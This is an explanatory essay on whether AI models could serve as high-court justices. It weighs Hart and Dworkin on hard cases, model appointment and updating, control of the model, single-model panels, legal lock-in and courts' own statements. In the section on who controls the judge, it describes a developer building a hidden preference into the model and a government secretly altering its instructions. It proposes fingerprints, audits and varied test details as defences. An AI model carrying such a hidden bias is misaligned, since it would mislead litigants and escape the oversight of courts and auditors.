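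Showing that an AI justice is accurate takes more than showing that it is even-handed, because somebody has to know the right answers to the cases it decides. Legal philosophers disagree about whether the hardest cases have right answers.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules have a settled core and uncertain edges. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may be unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric car. Hart thought that existing law sometimes gives no answer in such cases, so the judge must use discretion and make new law. The choice should rest on good reasons, but two careful judges could choose differently without either making a legal mistake.

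The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed, most famously in *Hard Cases* (1975). He held that the law contains principles as well as rules. In one of his examples, *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. The will was valid and the statute made no exception for murderers, but the judges relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. Dworkin thought judges in such cases are looking for law that already exists. In his view, the right answer comes from the interpretation that best fits past legal decisions and best justifies them morally. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with superhuman skill and patience, who could find it.

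An AI justice could come closer than any human to Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, because it could read every reported case before deciding. If Dworkin was right, it makes sense to call an AI accurate even on questions that divide the best lawyers. But finding the best justification for a body of law takes moral judgement, and there is no independent record to check the results against. People who lost could accept that the AI had read everything and still deny that it had understood justice. They would need to share many of its moral views to recognise that it was right.

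If Hart was right, some cases have no legally correct answer for an AI to find. These cases would be more common in high courts, which tend to take the ones that lower courts could not agree on. Suppose a high court hears 60 cases a year, and existing law settles only 15 of them. Being right about settled law 99 percent of the time would be a reason to let an AI decide those 15, but not to let it make law in the other 45. Human justices are also unelected in many countries, but elected politicians often choose them, partly for how they are likely to use their discretion.

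Even on Hart's view, people sometimes need a question settled more than they need a particular answer. Builders could work under either rule about spoken approval if they knew the rule before starting work. On Raz's account of authority, an AI court could have a good claim to settle such a question, because everybody does better by following one clear rule. The argument is much weaker for abortion, because people on each side would rather leave the question open than have it settled the wrong way.

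Hart's view doesn't have to damage a court's perceived legitimacy, at least for human judges. Gibson and Caldeira (2011), in *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?*, found that Americans can recognise that justices rely partly on their own values and still consider the Court legitimate, as long as they think the justices use their discretion in a principled way. People might believe this of a human justice because they know something about her life and hear her defend her views. To decide whether an AI was principled, they would have to rely on its pattern of rulings or the word of those who chose it.

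### Choosing a model as an appointment

Choosing an AI for a high court would be a political appointment. The five models that gave advice on breaking a contract disagreed sharply, and models are likely to differ at least as much on free speech or police powers.

Being able to test a model before appointing it would change the politics of choosing a judge. American presidents have sometimes been surprised by their own appointees. Davis and Hitt give the example of David Souter, whom President George H. W. Bush chose in 1990. Souter had left few clues to his opinions, which made him easier to confirm, and he turned out to be far more moderate than conservatives had hoped. A government could avoid such surprises with a model by asking it to decide 500 imaginary abortion cases. If the government disliked the answers, it could try another model or have the developer adjust this one.

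Open testing therefore helps people who want a biased judge as well as those who want a fair one. Human nominees usually decline to say how they would rule on disputed questions, but anyone who can run a model can test how it would rule, so senators would know which side they were voting for. Recent appointments were bitter even without this knowledge, with the Senate confirming Brett Kavanaugh by 50 votes to 48 and Amy Coney Barrett by 52 to 48.

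A country could make capture harder by requiring two-thirds of the legislature to approve the model, which would force the main parties to agree on one. They might never agree, or might settle on a model that avoided bold rulings. The country could also let the parties agree on a set of tests before anyone saw the candidate models' answers, so that each side chose standards without knowing which model those standards would favour.

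After the appointment, somebody would have to decide when to update the model. US justices serve for decades, partly so that a government can't punish them for their rulings. Developers replace their leading models far more often. If a court kept the same version for thirty years, it would miss improvements and might be stuck with known faults. If it accepted each new version automatically, the developer would in effect appoint a new justice every time.

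Treating a substantial update as a new appointment may be the safest approach. Before the legislature approved it, independent testers could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 cases and publish every case in which the result changed. Even if only 2 percent changed, the legislature would have 20 differences to examine, and one of them might concern the right to vote. Small security repairs could go through more quickly, though somebody would have to decide which repairs counted as small.

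### Who controls the judge

Even an honestly appointed AI justice would lack legitimacy if somebody could secretly change the model later. When Roosevelt wanted a friendlier Supreme Court in 1937, he had to ask Congress for extra justices, and the plan failed in public. A government with access to an AI justice might get friendlier rulings by altering the model's instructions, and citizens might notice only that the rulings had changed.

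A private company that built an AI judge could have billions at stake in a high court's cases on competition, copyright and liability for faulty products. A human justice with shares in a company can stay out of its cases, but if an AI held every seat, its withdrawal would leave no judge to hear the case.

In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022), the legal scholar Christoph Winter compares AI judges with human ones on equal treatment, transparency and independence. He thinks AI could improve equal treatment, and that its problems with transparency are serious but may be manageable. He is least confident about independence, because shifting power from human judges to advanced AI could upset the separation of powers, and it is unclear how to prevent that.

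The court could protect itself by keeping its own copy of the model on its own computers, publishing a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change, and letting outside auditors rerun its decisions. None of these steps would help if the developer had built in a hidden preference from the start. Testers might find one by varying details such as the name of a company in a case, but they would have to think of the right detail to vary.

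### Nine votes or one

High courts usually sit in panels, partly so that judges can catch one another's mistakes before they become law. If one model filled all nine seats on a court, the other eight votes might add almost nothing to the first. Using models from nine developers would help less than it seems, because leading models tend to make the same errors.

A court made up of a single AI would also have no dissenters. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation on trains. Only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. In 1954, the Court ruled unanimously against segregated schools. Harlan's dissent had put on record that a member of the Court thought the majority was wrong, and it gave later lawyers arguments they could use.

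An AI could easily write the best case against its own ruling, which would help lawyers and might show the losing side that the court had understood them. But this wouldn't be a real dissent, because no justice would have put a vote or reputation behind it. A panel of humans and an AI would keep real dissents, and the losing party could see whether the AI had cast the deciding vote.

People on the losing side also hope that the court's membership will change. In the experiment with the gavel and robes, roughly two-thirds of participants wanted more justices who agreed with them after an unwelcome ruling. That hope can keep people working within the system, because they can try to win the next election and the next appointment. Under an AI court, the same people would presumably demand a different model. If there were no lawful way to get one, they could only put up with the court or attack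 it.

### Law that stops changing

In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof warns that bringing AI into judging could make law harder to change. Human judges adjust the law gradually as society changes, often without saying so. A system that learns from past decisions may keep repeating the values in them, and later systems then learn from its rulings.

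Learning from old cases doesn't by itself prevent new ideas, since modern language models can produce arguments that no court has ever accepted. The greater danger may be in how people choose a model, because consistency is one of the main attractions of an AI judge, and a court that tests for it will tend to pick a model that sticks to precedent. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o and most of the newer models followed the earlier decision more closely than the human judges did.

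A US Supreme Court justice who always followed precedent would have voted to keep the right to abortion in 2022 and school segregation in 1954. People who want a more consistent high court often have only one of these cases in mind. Developers of an AI judge would have to tell it, or train it to judge, when an old decision is bad enough to abandon. This is one of the most political questions a high court faces, and they would have to answer it in advance for every area of law.

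Lock-in would matter less where a legislature can easily correct the court. If an AI required signatures on building contracts long after everyone had stopped signing them, a short statute would fix that. Constitutional rights are harder to change, so a mistake about them could last for generations. A country could require the AI to reconsider its constitutional rulings after a fixed period, with fresh arguments and a newly approved model, but people could then rely on those rulings less.

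### What courts say about themselves

Judges have been fairly clear that they don't want AI to replace them. In his *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, US Chief Justice John Roberts predicted that human judges would be around for a while, but that AI would significantly affect their work. He cited the human-AI fairness gap, which he described as a public belief that human decisions are "fairer than whatever the machine spits out". He also argued that appeal judges must often decide how the law should develop in new areas. In his view, AI can inform these decisions but not make them, because it relies largely on existing information.

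The fairness gap supports this position less than it may seem to, because none of Chen and colleagues' participants read about a high court making law. The belief that humans are fairer also concerns perceived legitimacy, which can change. Roberts's argument about developing the law is more relevant to his own court, but it depends on what AI can do, and models have improved greatly since 2023.

Other courts have limited the use of AI in judging. The Federal Court of Canada promised in December 2023 not to use automated tools in making its judgments without first consulting the public. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which a judge had asked ChatGPT questions while deciding whether an autistic child should get free treatment. It let the decision stand but held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. In 2025, the High Court in the Indian state of Kerala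 barred the district courts below it from using AI to reach findings or judgments.

These documents mostly concern judges who might delegate their work without permission. They don't settle whether a country could openly give that work to an AI through new legislation or a constitutional amendment. Judges also have an interest in the answer, as members of any profession would. Canada recognised that judges should not make this choice alone when it promised to consult the public.

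A high court could let people get to know an AI before giving it any power. Before the judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union rule on some cases, officials called advocates general publish opinions on how to decide them. The judges often agree but don't have to. An AI could publish opinions in the same way, and the human judges would explain any disagreement. Ten years of this would show whether the AI treated different governments alike, and whether people who lost their cases thought it had understood them better than the judges had. But if the judges came to follow the AI almost every time, an AI that nobody had appointed would be deciding the country's hardest cases.
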